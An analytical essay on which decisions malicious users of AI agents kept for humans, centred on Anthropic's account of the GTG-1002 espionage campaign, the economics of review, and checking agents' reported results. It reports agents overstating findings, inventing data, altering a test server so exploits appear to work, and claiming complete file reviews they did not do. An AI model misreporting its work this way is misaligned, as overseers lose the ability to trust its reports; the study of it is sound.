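# What the human checkpoints kept by malicious AI users show about where agents still fail

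## What a human checkpoint is and what it can prove

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work towards a goal over many steps. A misuser is a person or group that uses an AI system for a harmful purpose its provider forbids, such as espionage, theft, fraud or propaganda. AI companies ban the misusers they catch and publish reports on some of them. In many of these reports, agents did most of the work while people kept a few decisions for themselves.

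The fullest recent account of human checkpoints is *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Agents carried out or coordinated the work in most of the cyber cases, but Anthropic writes that "humans have retained the decisions that matter most to them". It lists choosing targets, turning findings into money and reviewing results. Humans may have kept some of these decisions because agents cannot yet make them, but they would keep others even if the agent never made a mistake.

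Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in an online shop. The agent reads the code, writes a change, tests it and publishes the new version. A chain of tasks like this, in which each step uses the output of the one before, is a pipeline. The programmer, who can start, steer or stop it, is the operator. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the product's original default mode, in which the agent asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Each of those pauses is a checkpoint, a point in a pipeline where work waits for a human to decide, check or act. The software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions is the scaffold, and whoever writes the scaffold decides how many checkpoints to include, if any.

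Malicious users build the same kind of pipeline. Anthropic gives each group it catches a GTG number (for "generative threat group"), such as GTG-1002 for the state-sponsored group behind a 2025 espionage campaign.

### Why misusers' choices are worth studying

A bank's checkpoints are poor evidence about agents, because a rule may require a human signature however good the agent is. *The Checking Problem* (2026) explores the possibility that the cost of checking limits AI deployment in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. Ordinary users' checkpoints are also hard to interpret, because many users keep the default settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Manual approval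 was the default at the time, so part of the increase may only reflect users getting round to changing the setting.

Malicious users who stop an agent's work to review something probably have a good reason. No regulator requires the review, and they want to save labour because running more operations at once can earn them more. They also bear the consequences of the agent's mistakes, since a failed break-in earns nothing and a clumsy one may expose them.

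This incentive is weaker than it first appears, though, because damage to a victim's systems doesn't hurt the misuser unless it exposes the operation. Some misusers also don't pay for computing. One activist hacker in Anthropic's 2026 cases ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, so someone else paid for any wasted runs. Misusers can therefore tolerate errors that a company would not.

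### Reasons to keep a human

For judging agents, the most important reason to keep a checkpoint is that the agent makes mistakes. It may choose a wrong step, lose track of a long task or make a false success claim, which is a report that it achieved something it didn't. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and people had to validate them.

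An agent's error rate alone rarely determines whether a person checks its work, because the consequences of an error differ so much from step to step. Misfiling one stolen document in a thousand is a nuisance, but alerting a victim's security team once in a thousand actions could end a campaign that took months to prepare. An operator might therefore let an agent file documents unwatched but supervise it during the intrusion, even if its error rate is the same for both.

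Review can also take so little time, compared with the work it protects, that an operator would keep it even for a very good agent. In two worked examples from the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic gives one to six hours for the agent's work and two to twenty minutes for human review.

Operators also keep checkpoints for reasons that have little to do with the agent's quality. Some decisions depend on what the operator wants. Even a perfect agent can't know which ministry a spy agency cares about this month unless somebody tells it, so an operator who picks the target is giving an order rather than correcting a weakness. Other tasks need a real person, such as a face-to-face meeting.

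Sometimes the model refuses a task. A Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-04001 used Claude to help produce propaganda for the Central African Republic. Claude refused to name real people as militants in material meant to prompt security action against them, and the operator switched to stories with anonymous sources. When a refusal leads a person to write a passage by hand, an outsider who sees only which work the person did and which the model did could easily conclude that the model lacked the skill to write it.

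Distrust and habit can also lead an operator to keep a human checkpoint. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of cybercrime forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) describe a market in which no institution protects a new venture from predatory competitors. An operator in that market has good reason to keep personal control of the money and stolen goods, even if other people or AI do the rest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas also expect adoption to be slow and piecemeal, with people copying early successes instead of exploring everything a new tool can do, and they note that old, ready-made scripts may still cost less than AI.

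Lawful users show the same habit. Anthropic's autonomy study found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases. If ability alone set the length, we would expect a jump with each release, so part of the growth probably came from people learning to trust a tool they already had.

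Anthropic compared this with an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5, then a recent model, had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. This means the model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled human nearly five hours. Anthropic points out that the two numbers measure different things, since a fast agent can finish a five-hour human task in far less time. It concluded that users allowed agents less freedom than the agents could handle.

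Defaults can influence malicious users too. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code. Some of those users' approval steps may have been Claude Code defaults.

Several of these reasons can apply at once. When Anthropic sorted 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. In 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. Only some of these interruptions were caused by the agent's failures, and even the largest group includes both mistakes by the agent and cases where nobody had given it the facts it needed.

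### When review pays

Error, loss and the cost of review fit into one rule. Let p be the agent's error rate on a step, q the chance that a human reviewer catches an error, L the loss from an error that slips through, and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Without review the operator expects to lose p × L. With review the operator pays c and still loses p × (1 − q) × L to the errors that the reviewer misses. Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when

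p × q × L > c.

The break-even error rate is c / (q × L), where c is the cost of a review, q is the share of errors it catches, and L is the cost of an error. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches 80% of errors. If an error costs $50,000, the break-even rate is 20 / 40,000, or 0.05%, so review saves the operator money when the agent errs more than once in 2,000 attempts. If an error costs $10, a $20 review saves at most $8 even when the agent is always wrong. These amounts are illustrative; no published report gives real ones for a misuser.

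The idea comes from factory inspection. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, argued that under certain conditions a buyer of parts should inspect either all of them or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) reproduces two of his examples. A television maker spent $0.30 to test each circuit when a bad one cost $30 to repair later, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. The company tested every circuit, but only 0.015% were bad, so it should have tested none. A department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while a mistake cost $500 to correct. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so checking every transaction was worthwhile, even though 999 in 1,000 had no errors.

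Deming's version assumes that inspection catches every defect. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead gives the reviewer a residual error rate and arrives at a condition equivalent to the one above. It also concludes that no single threshold suits tasks with different losses, review costs and reviewers. Deming's rule also requires a stable defect rate, as Papadakis stresses in a study of manufacturing cases. An agent that meets a new victim's network every week is unlikely to have one, and an operator who does not know p has a reason to keep checking the agent's work.

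The reviewer's q may be much lower than 0.8. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check its default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so a criminal with money at stake may well read more carefully.

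A better display may not make human reviewers more accurate. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in an agent's work. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

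With the review still priced at $20, a weaker reviewer changes the break-even rate as follows:

| Loss from one error | Break-even error rate if the reviewer catches 80% | Break-even error rate if the reviewer catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | review never pays | review never pays |
| $100 | 25% | review never pays |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 14.7% |
| $50,000 | 0.05% | 0.29% |

An operator who approves every command gets little protection from doing so, while one who stops the pipeline at a few large decisions may get more. Claude Code users seem to scrutinize large decisions more closely. Anthropic found that they approve 97% of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users may reject a plan because they wanted something else, though, and not because the plan was bad.

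### What a kept or dropped checkpoint proves

A kept checkpoint does not prove that the agent cannot do the step. In the $50,000 example, a sensible operator would keep checking a capable agent that succeeds 999 times in 1,000, because its error rate is still twice the break-even rate.

Finding out how good the agent is can also be difficult. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how many error-free results a person would have to check before dropping the review with 95% confidence. The number is about three divided by the break-even error rate. In Lijo's example, where finding a defect takes five minutes on average and missing one wastes ten hours, the break-even rate is about 0.85% and the person needs 352 clean drafts in a row. At a break-even rate of 0.05%, the person needs about 6,000. A group that attacks thirty organisations will never collect that many comparable results,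 so it may keep a human at the steps where a mistake would do it the most harm simply because it cannot tell whether the agent is good enough.

Trusting an AI too little also wastes less time than trusting it too much. In Lijo's model, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, counting the time lost to missed defects, while one who believes it is ten times less reliable loses about seven. Operators who sense this will keep some checkpoints longer than they need to.

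A dropped checkpoint doesn't prove that the agent is reliable either. If an error costs $10, the operator should let the agent run however often it fails. Much high-volume crime is probably like this, since one failed attempt among thousands costs next to nothing. Anthropic observes that autonomy lowers an attacker's costs while leaving the possible payoff about the same, which makes marginal targets worth trying and favours high-volume operations with little human attention. Operators also have reason to drop checkpoints when speed matters. Anthropic describes break-ins that took two or three hours, and an operator who had to wake up and approve something halfway through could lose more to the delay than the review was worth.

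People also drop checks because they trust too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in short briefs drafted by another AI from company filings. When Lijo gave the reviewer an error rate a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer figures, and the share of briefs that went out with a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment used one model under stated costs, and Lijo does not extend the result to people. It does show that a reviewer can drop checks even when the work has not improved.

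Having many human checkpoints doesn't make an operation less harmful. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's 2026 cases came from operations in which a human directed every step.

Learning about an agent from a checkpoint takes more than knowing that the checkpoint exists. A record of what the reviewers corrected would help, as would laboratory tests of agents on the same kind of step. The best evidence would come from an operator who dropped a check when a better model arrived, while the stakes and the cost of review stayed the same.

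### What threat reports leave out

Most of the evidence on the checkpoints malicious users keep comes from the companies whose models they misused, and those companies choose what to publish. Anthropic says that it picked its 2026 cases for being the most notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse. Guru and colleagues used a much larger sample, but they included only banned accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. In that sample, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise.

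Hughes and colleagues are more suspicious, warning that security companies have clear incentives to present small experiments as a major phenomenon and that AI companies generally keep the underlying data private. In a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts, they found little sign that AI had disrupted cybercrime. Their study leaves out state spies and serious organised crime, so it does not contradict the company reports about those groups, but it does give reason not to treat a dozen striking cases as typical of ordinary criminals.

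Each provider also sees only its own platform. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that misusers rarely stick to one platform and may use different companies' models at different points in the same operation. Anthropic cannot see an influence operation after it goes live. Providers mostly infer human activity rather than observe it directly. For GTG-1002, Anthropic estimated the human share of the effort at 10 to 20% based on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns.

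Anthropic can't always tell from its logs whether a person was involved in a decision. If a rival company's model chose the next target and a script passed the choice to Claude, the instruction might look in the logs as if a person had typed it. An agent that seems to run alone may also hand its results to a human reviewer outside the provider's view, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its study of ordinary users.

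Finally, the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report all involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, but it says their safeguards greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. We can therefore infer little about what misusers would have delegated to them. The recorded checkpoints were kept by people using weaker models, some as far back as September 2025, so they lag behind what the best agents can do.

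## The 2025 espionage campaign that kept four to six human decisions

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group it calls GTG-1002 using Claude Code to break into organisations. It later concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of each attack. People directed the work much more closely in an extortion case that Anthropic reported earlier that year.

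Anthropic gave the count of human decisions in a shorter announcement, as "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". "Hacking campaign" seems to mean the attack on a single target, because operators began each campaign by entering a target. If all 30 attacks had run to the end, people would have made 120 to 180 of these decisions. Most attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower. Later retellings are less precise. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, omits the "perhaps" and reads as if people made four to six decisions across all thirty targets.

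### Who decided at each stage

Anthropic divides the operation into six stages:

| Stage | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Starting an attack | Very little | Which organisation to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Surveyed the systems of several targets at once | Whether the findings justified going further |
| Finding and testing weaknesses | Looked for a way in and wrote up the evidence | Whether to begin the actual break-in |
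| Moving through the network | Collected login details, tested them and worked out where they led | Whether to use the stolen logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take and what to keep |
| Documentation | Kept records of the whole attack | What to do next with the access gained |

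Anthropic doesn't list the four to six decisions, but the table suggests a way to count them. The four would be naming the target, approving the break-in, authorising the use of stolen logins and choosing the data. There are six if entering sensitive systems and deciding what to keep count as separate decisions.

The best-documented human decision is the approval before a break-in. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says Claude sent its list of findings back to a person and did not start the next step until that person had reviewed it.

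Anthropic is less clear about how much control people had over stolen logins. In its overview, it writes that people authorised the use of these logins to move through a network. In its account of that stage, Claude had far more freedom. It tested the logins across many systems by itself, and people only reviewed the logins and approved access to particularly sensitive systems.

Human approval of the data came late in the process. In the one example Anthropic describes in detail, Claude had already logged in, created an account the group could use to return, downloaded the results and sorted them before a person read its summary. A victim's security team might notice a new account, yet nobody had to approve creating it. In that example, the checkpoint probably did more to select useful intelligence than to prevent a serious mistake.

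What we can learn from the checkpoints depends on who put them there, and the operators probably did. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, testified to Congress in December 2025 that "the models still requested approval" before moving on (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That wording alone could refer to Claude Code's default requests for permission, but the group had written its own scaffold, which tracked each attack and controlled the move from one stage to the next.

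People also had to build that scaffold, which Klein told CyberScoop was the hardest part of the system. The four to six decisions exclude this work because the group did it before the attacks began. People also did some work afterwards. Anthropic found evidence that the group passed its access to other teams once the first intrusions had met their goals, but we can learn little from Anthropic's figures about how much those teams delegated to AI.

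### How much human time the checkpoints took

Anthropic gives timings for two parts of the operation. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

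These ranges put the human share of the working time between about 1% and 14%. The low figure combines the shortest review with the longest agent run (2 minutes against 4 hours), and the high figure combines the longest review with the shortest run (10 minutes against 1 hour). But short reviews probably went with short runs and long reviews with long runs, which would make the human share about 3 to 5%.

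Anthropic's estimate of the human share is higher, at 10 to 20% of total effort, but the company does not explain how it calculated the figure or what it counted as effort. In testimony, Graham treated the figure as a share of tasks, saying that Claude automated 80 to 90% of them and that people reviewed its output or gave it directions in the rest. A person can handle a tenth of the tasks in much less than a tenth of the time, so the estimate needn't conflict with the timing examples. It may also include choosing targets and fixing problems, which those examples leave out.

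Graham also gave the committee a preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one human operator. That would make the operator one worker in eleven, or about 9%, which is close to the bottom of Anthropic's range. Both figures come from the same investigation, so neither independently supports the other.

The short reviews are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Claude's false claims of success forced the operators to validate all its results carefully, because ten minutes is not long to check up to four hours of work. The operators may have checked only the few findings that determined the next step, or done the rest of their checking on systems that Anthropic couldn't see.

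The operators' working hours suggest that the campaign's pace depended more on people than the review times imply. According to Klein, the usage logs show activity mostly between 9am and 6pm, with none at weekends. Graham added that the operators took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. Anthropic cites this pattern as evidence that the group was Chinese. The pattern also bears on autonomy, because if the software needed a person only once every few hours, the operators could have started a long run at 6pm and collected the results in the morning. They seem to have rarely done this. Perhaps they wanted someone present in case an attack went wrong, or perhaps they had no reason to hurry.

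### Why the operators would keep such cheap reviews

A person making four to six decisions on each of 30 targets, at two to twenty minutes per decision, would spend between 4 and 60 hours in total. This assumes that every attack reached the last stage and that the other decisions took about as long as the two in Anthropic's examples. Even then, removing every checkpoint would have saved the group at most about a week and a half of one employee's work.

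The rule for when review is worthwhile, p × q × L > c, gives the same answer when we measure losses and review effort in working time. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors. If an error that slips through wastes an eight-hour day, review saves time on average whenever the agent is wrong more than 2.6% of the time. If an error exposes the operation and destroys 500 hours of preparation, the threshold falls to about one error in 2,400 attempts. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers caught, the thresholds rise to about 15% and one in 400.

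Agents at the time were probably wrong more often than that. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Mozilla, told the same congressional hearing about a Stanford test in which an autonomous agent looked for security weaknesses in a live network. The agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers, and 82% of its findings were valid. If GTG-1002's agents were about as accurate, nearly a fifth of their findings were wrong, and a ten-minute review would have been worthwhile even from the inattentive reviewer. At a tenth of that error rate, review would still have been justified wherever a mistake could expose the operation.

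These minutes don't include the time agents spent waiting for an answer. An agent that reached a checkpoint at six on a Friday evening might have waited 63 hours, until Monday morning. But the group was working on many targets at once, so a delay on one didn't leave its operators idle, and a spy agency can often wait a weekend for its data.

The operators also had little time to learn which checks they could drop. Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm and banned the accounts over the following ten days. With more time, GTG-1002 might have loosened its control, as experienced Claude Code users do.

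Agent error explains some of these decisions better than others. A human would have to name the targets even if Claude never made a mistake, because the choice depends on what the sponsor wants to know, and the same is partly true of deciding which data to keep. Unreliability more plausibly explains why humans approved break-ins and the use of stolen logins. Claude sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, and acting on a false finding could waste effort or alert the victim. But an error at these steps would also have the worst consequences, which may be reason enough to keep both approvals.

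### The dispute over Anthropic's account

Several security researchers doubt that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic suggested. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, finds the 90% figure hard to accept because it is still difficult to link the phases of a complex attack without human validation. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thinks many of the details are plausible but the overall account is probably overstated.

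Anthropic's full report describes people checking the work between phases, so part of this disagreement is about labels. A person who approves every important transition may do only a tenth of the tasks and still control the operation. Anthropic's announcement called the campaign a large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", which hides that control. Klein more cautiously told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The heading of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) calls it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the recorded decisions better.

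Doubts about the percentage itself are harder to answer. Anthropic argues that the pace of activity, with several operations a second, proves that the model was working autonomously. That pace rules out a person typing every instruction, but ordinary scripts can run just as fast, so it doesn't distinguish their work from the model's decisions. Mitrokotsa thinks existing software could have achieved similar efficiencies. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were. A day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic also had to correct "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

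Other critics focused on missing evidence. When investigators describe an intrusion, they usually publish indicators of compromise, such as traces of the attackers' software or the addresses of their computers, so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic published none. Murray (2025) points out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that possible victims therefore had no way to tell whether this campaign had reached them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the report contained no actionable intelligence and that defenders could already detect the techniques it described. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Private sharing helps those organisations protect themselves, but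 it does not let independent researchers test Anthropic's account of who decided what.

Beaumont was right that the techniques were ordinary, and Anthropic's Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, although it had used only 30 catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. They attributed the score to how the group had used an agent to connect the steps of an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, had earlier told Live Science that the attacks were trivial and that the frightening part was that the AI had coordinated them largely by itself. Jason Healey, a Columbia researcher quoted in Breaking Defense's *Chinese use of Claude AI for hacking will drive demand for AI* (2025), said that earlier reports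 of AI in cyber operations had covered only one or a few steps, whereas Claude seemed to have automated most of the chain.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build something in-house, and she suggested that they wanted to be seen. If so, saving labour was not their only aim, and their checkpoints are weaker evidence of how much they trusted the agent. Two other explanations don't require the group to have wanted publicity. Healey thought automation would make China's weakest teams more productive and free its best ones for the hardest targets. Joshua Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, noted that public tools let a skilled group keep its own specialised ones hidden.

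There is still little public corroboration of Anthropic's account. The campaign now has an entry in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit organisation MITRE. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes the operation to an actor with a likely connection to China and includes the human approval before data left the victim's systems. But its file version, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, cites Anthropic's report as the source for every technique. The entry suggests that MITRE considered the account credible enough to catalogue, but it adds no independent evidence. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, said in a March 2026 talk that the operation had worked, but he also took Anthropic's report as his starting point, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026).

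A victim could provide better evidence, though its records would mostly show what happened on its network, not whether a person or a model had ordered it. Jeremy Kirk, a cyber analyst who accepts that AI will let attackers work at greater scale, said in Information Age's *World's first large-scale cyberattack executed by AI* that he would like to hear from one of the 30 targets. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's platform, where a team was watching for abuse.

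SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built a group of cooperating agents to test whether such an operation was feasible. daily.dev's summary *Can AI attack the cloud?* describes how the agents started from one broad instruction and eventually extracted data from a closed test system. They relied on existing security mistakes, and a person occasionally had to step in. This makes Anthropic's description of long stretches of unsupervised work more believable, but it cannot confirm the 80 to 90% figure. The researchers' interventions also differed from GTG-1002's planned approvals because they came when the agents needed help.

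## Checking whether the agent's reported results are true

In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude reported logins that did not work, announced critical discoveries that turned out to be public information, and occasionally made up data. Anthropic called the need to validate every result an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

At this kind of checkpoint, a person or a program tests each finding the agent reports, and the operation builds on it only if it passes. Testing early matters because errors compound when each step depends on the one before. If 82% of an agent's findings are true and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that all the findings are true after five unchecked steps is 0.82⁵, or about 37%. If only 55% are true, the chance falls to about 5%.

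### Agents and professionals on the same network

Both percentages come from the Stanford test that Michael Coates described to Congress. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. They gave the same task to six existing agent systems and two versions of ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built. The professionals had up to ten hours, and the researchers counted only what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours.

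| Who searched | Findings submitted | Valid findings | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals, combined | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Three existing agent systems, combined | 19 | 12 | 63% |

The other three existing systems submitted nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled. The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals on a score that rewarded difficult and serious findings.

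The professionals were more accurate partly because they checked their own results. All of them ran automated tools and then validated the output by hand, though the weaker ones did less of this. ARTEMIS also had a module, the least expensive of the scaffold's three parts to run, that tried to confirm each finding was relevant and reproducible before submitting it. The 82% and 55% figures were therefore measured after an automatic check.

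One of the errors that got through shows how such a check can fail. ARTEMIS tried some default passwords, received the standard code for a successful web request and reported that it had logged in. The code meant only that a page had loaded, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen that at once.

This was a small study of one network, whose IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The models are also old now (the mixed version used Claude Sonnet 4 for most of its work), and newer ones may well submit fewer false findings.

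### Handing the test to software

In several of the 2026 cases that Anthropic describes, the operator no longer seems to have tested findings personally. One operator, GTG-50020, is a Russian-speaking criminal who stole data from hotel-booking and financial companies before turning to AI companies. In one of GTG-50020's workflows, agents searched for ways into a target, and a finding entered a running report only if it passed a second test for working access. The workflow then moved on to the next target.

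Anthropic calls this workflow human-directed but doesn't say who or what ran the second test. Software probably ran it, since the only job Anthropic mentions for the operator is keeping the files, one per target, that launched the agents. The pace of the attacks doesn't rule out a person, though. A campaign from the same infrastructure attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, and one person could have repeated the tests for seven or eight companies a day.

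GTG-50029, an activist hacker who used stolen API keys, had sub-agents (agents that carry out tasks for another agent) vet findings from different AI models. The hacker worked alone, tracked 42 target organisations and got inside at least 14, so vetting everything by hand would have taken up much of the campaign.

The clearest examples of automatic testing come from the trade in stolen credentials. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, tested credentials in bulk before using or selling them. One of them searched 1.8 million mobile apps for exposed credentials and sent only the verified ones to a group chat. Espionage groups also automated tests. GTG-10007's agents, for example, tried their attack code on lab copies of the products they were targeting.

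Cost probably explains much of the change. A $20 human review loses money when an error costs only $10, but an automatic login test that costs one cent and catches every failure saves money if more than one login in a thousand is bad. Operators can now check results that weren't worth paying a person to check, so total checking may have risen even as people did less of it.

However, automatic tests existed before 2026. GTG-1002's scaffold had components for confirming that an attack had worked, and Claude tested stolen logins by itself. False claims still reached the operators. This may be because the same agent ran the tests and wrote up the results, so it could misread a test or invent an outcome. GTG-50020's workflow kept a finding out of the report until it had passed testing again. Anthropic doesn't say how many false findings this stopped, or how many GTG-50029's sub-agents caught.

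### Results that are hard to test automatically

GTG-1002's agent made two main kinds of false claim, which need very different checks. A program can check a claimed login by trying it and recording whether it opens the account. Checking whether a claimed discovery is already public requires a search. A published copy proves that it is, but finding none proves little, because the search may have missed one. If an agent does the search, its report that it found nothing also needs checking.

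A document's importance is harder to test, and GTG-1002's operators kept the final say on it. It depends on what the sponsor already knows and plans to do, and little of that is visible from inside a victim's network. A second model can offer another opinion, but the operation can't check that opinion against an outcome until an analyst uses the document.

Re-testing also checks only what the agent reported. Eight of the ten professionals in the Stanford study found a flaw that gave them control of a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reached the same system, submitted some minor problems and moved on. Even a perfect re-test would have confirmed those problems and missed the serious flaw.

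### The exploits of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, patches appeared for two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Hundreds of purported exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) appeared within days, but most did not work and were probably AI-generated, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, an account of a quarterly report by Google's threat researchers.

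Two days after the patches, dozens of experts told Greig (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026) that no attack had yet succeeded and that most of the published code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. A standard protection on real servers blocked that code. The security company Sophos also got this wrong. It reported a successful attack, then retracted the report and said it had seen only a few failed attempts.

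Some of the exploits came with convincing evidence. *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026) describes demonstrations in which the AI model had changed the test server, adding a severe weakness that an ordinary server would not have. The exploit worked on the altered server, and the person who had asked for it received a transcript as proof. Taylor, a developer, advised running the code oneself on an ordinary server. This keeps the test out of the agent's control, which matters because an automatic test is weak evidence if the agent being tested can alter it. GTG-1002's operators lacked this separation if Claude was both running the tests and reporting on them.

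Not all of the non-working exploits were false success claims by agents, because people also publish fakes knowingly. Peterson (2026) writes in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that some do it to gain attention, spread disinformation or improve a CV. Peterson works at VulnCheck, where staff review published exploits. They had accepted about 51% of new ones on GitHub in the previous couple of years, but the rate had fallen to about 45% by August 2026. They most often rejected entries because they contained no exploit at all, and next most often because they were AI-generated fakes. Published exploits were already unreliable before AI, which seems to have somewhat increased the proportion of bad ones while adding to the volume.

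Attackers used the broken code anyway. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert whom Greig interviewed, thought many of the reported attacks were mass attempts with laboratory exploits that could not succeed. That makes sense if an attempt takes almost no effort. An attacker who can try thousands of servers automatically has little reason to test the code first, because running it on those servers shows whether it works. The fully automated system that Otto describes, exploit_agent, likewise drafts exploits and runs them without human review.

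Working attacks on the two flaws, popularly known as PHP2Shell, did follow. VulnCheck's own specialists bypassed the protection within two days, though they said it was far from trivial. By 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) was reporting 24 compromised firewalls after attacks on targets in four countries. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, describes the situation fairly well. Attackers could exploit the flaws, but most of the many people who believed their AI model had already done so were wrong.

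### False claims in newer models

Laboratory tests show that the problem persists in newer models than the ones GTG-1002 used. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (September 2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files. The tasks included auditing the security of a billing service and checking some mathematical proofs. Every set was short enough for each model to handle at once, so nothing stopped the agents from finishing. The instructions did not pressure them to exaggerate.

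The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

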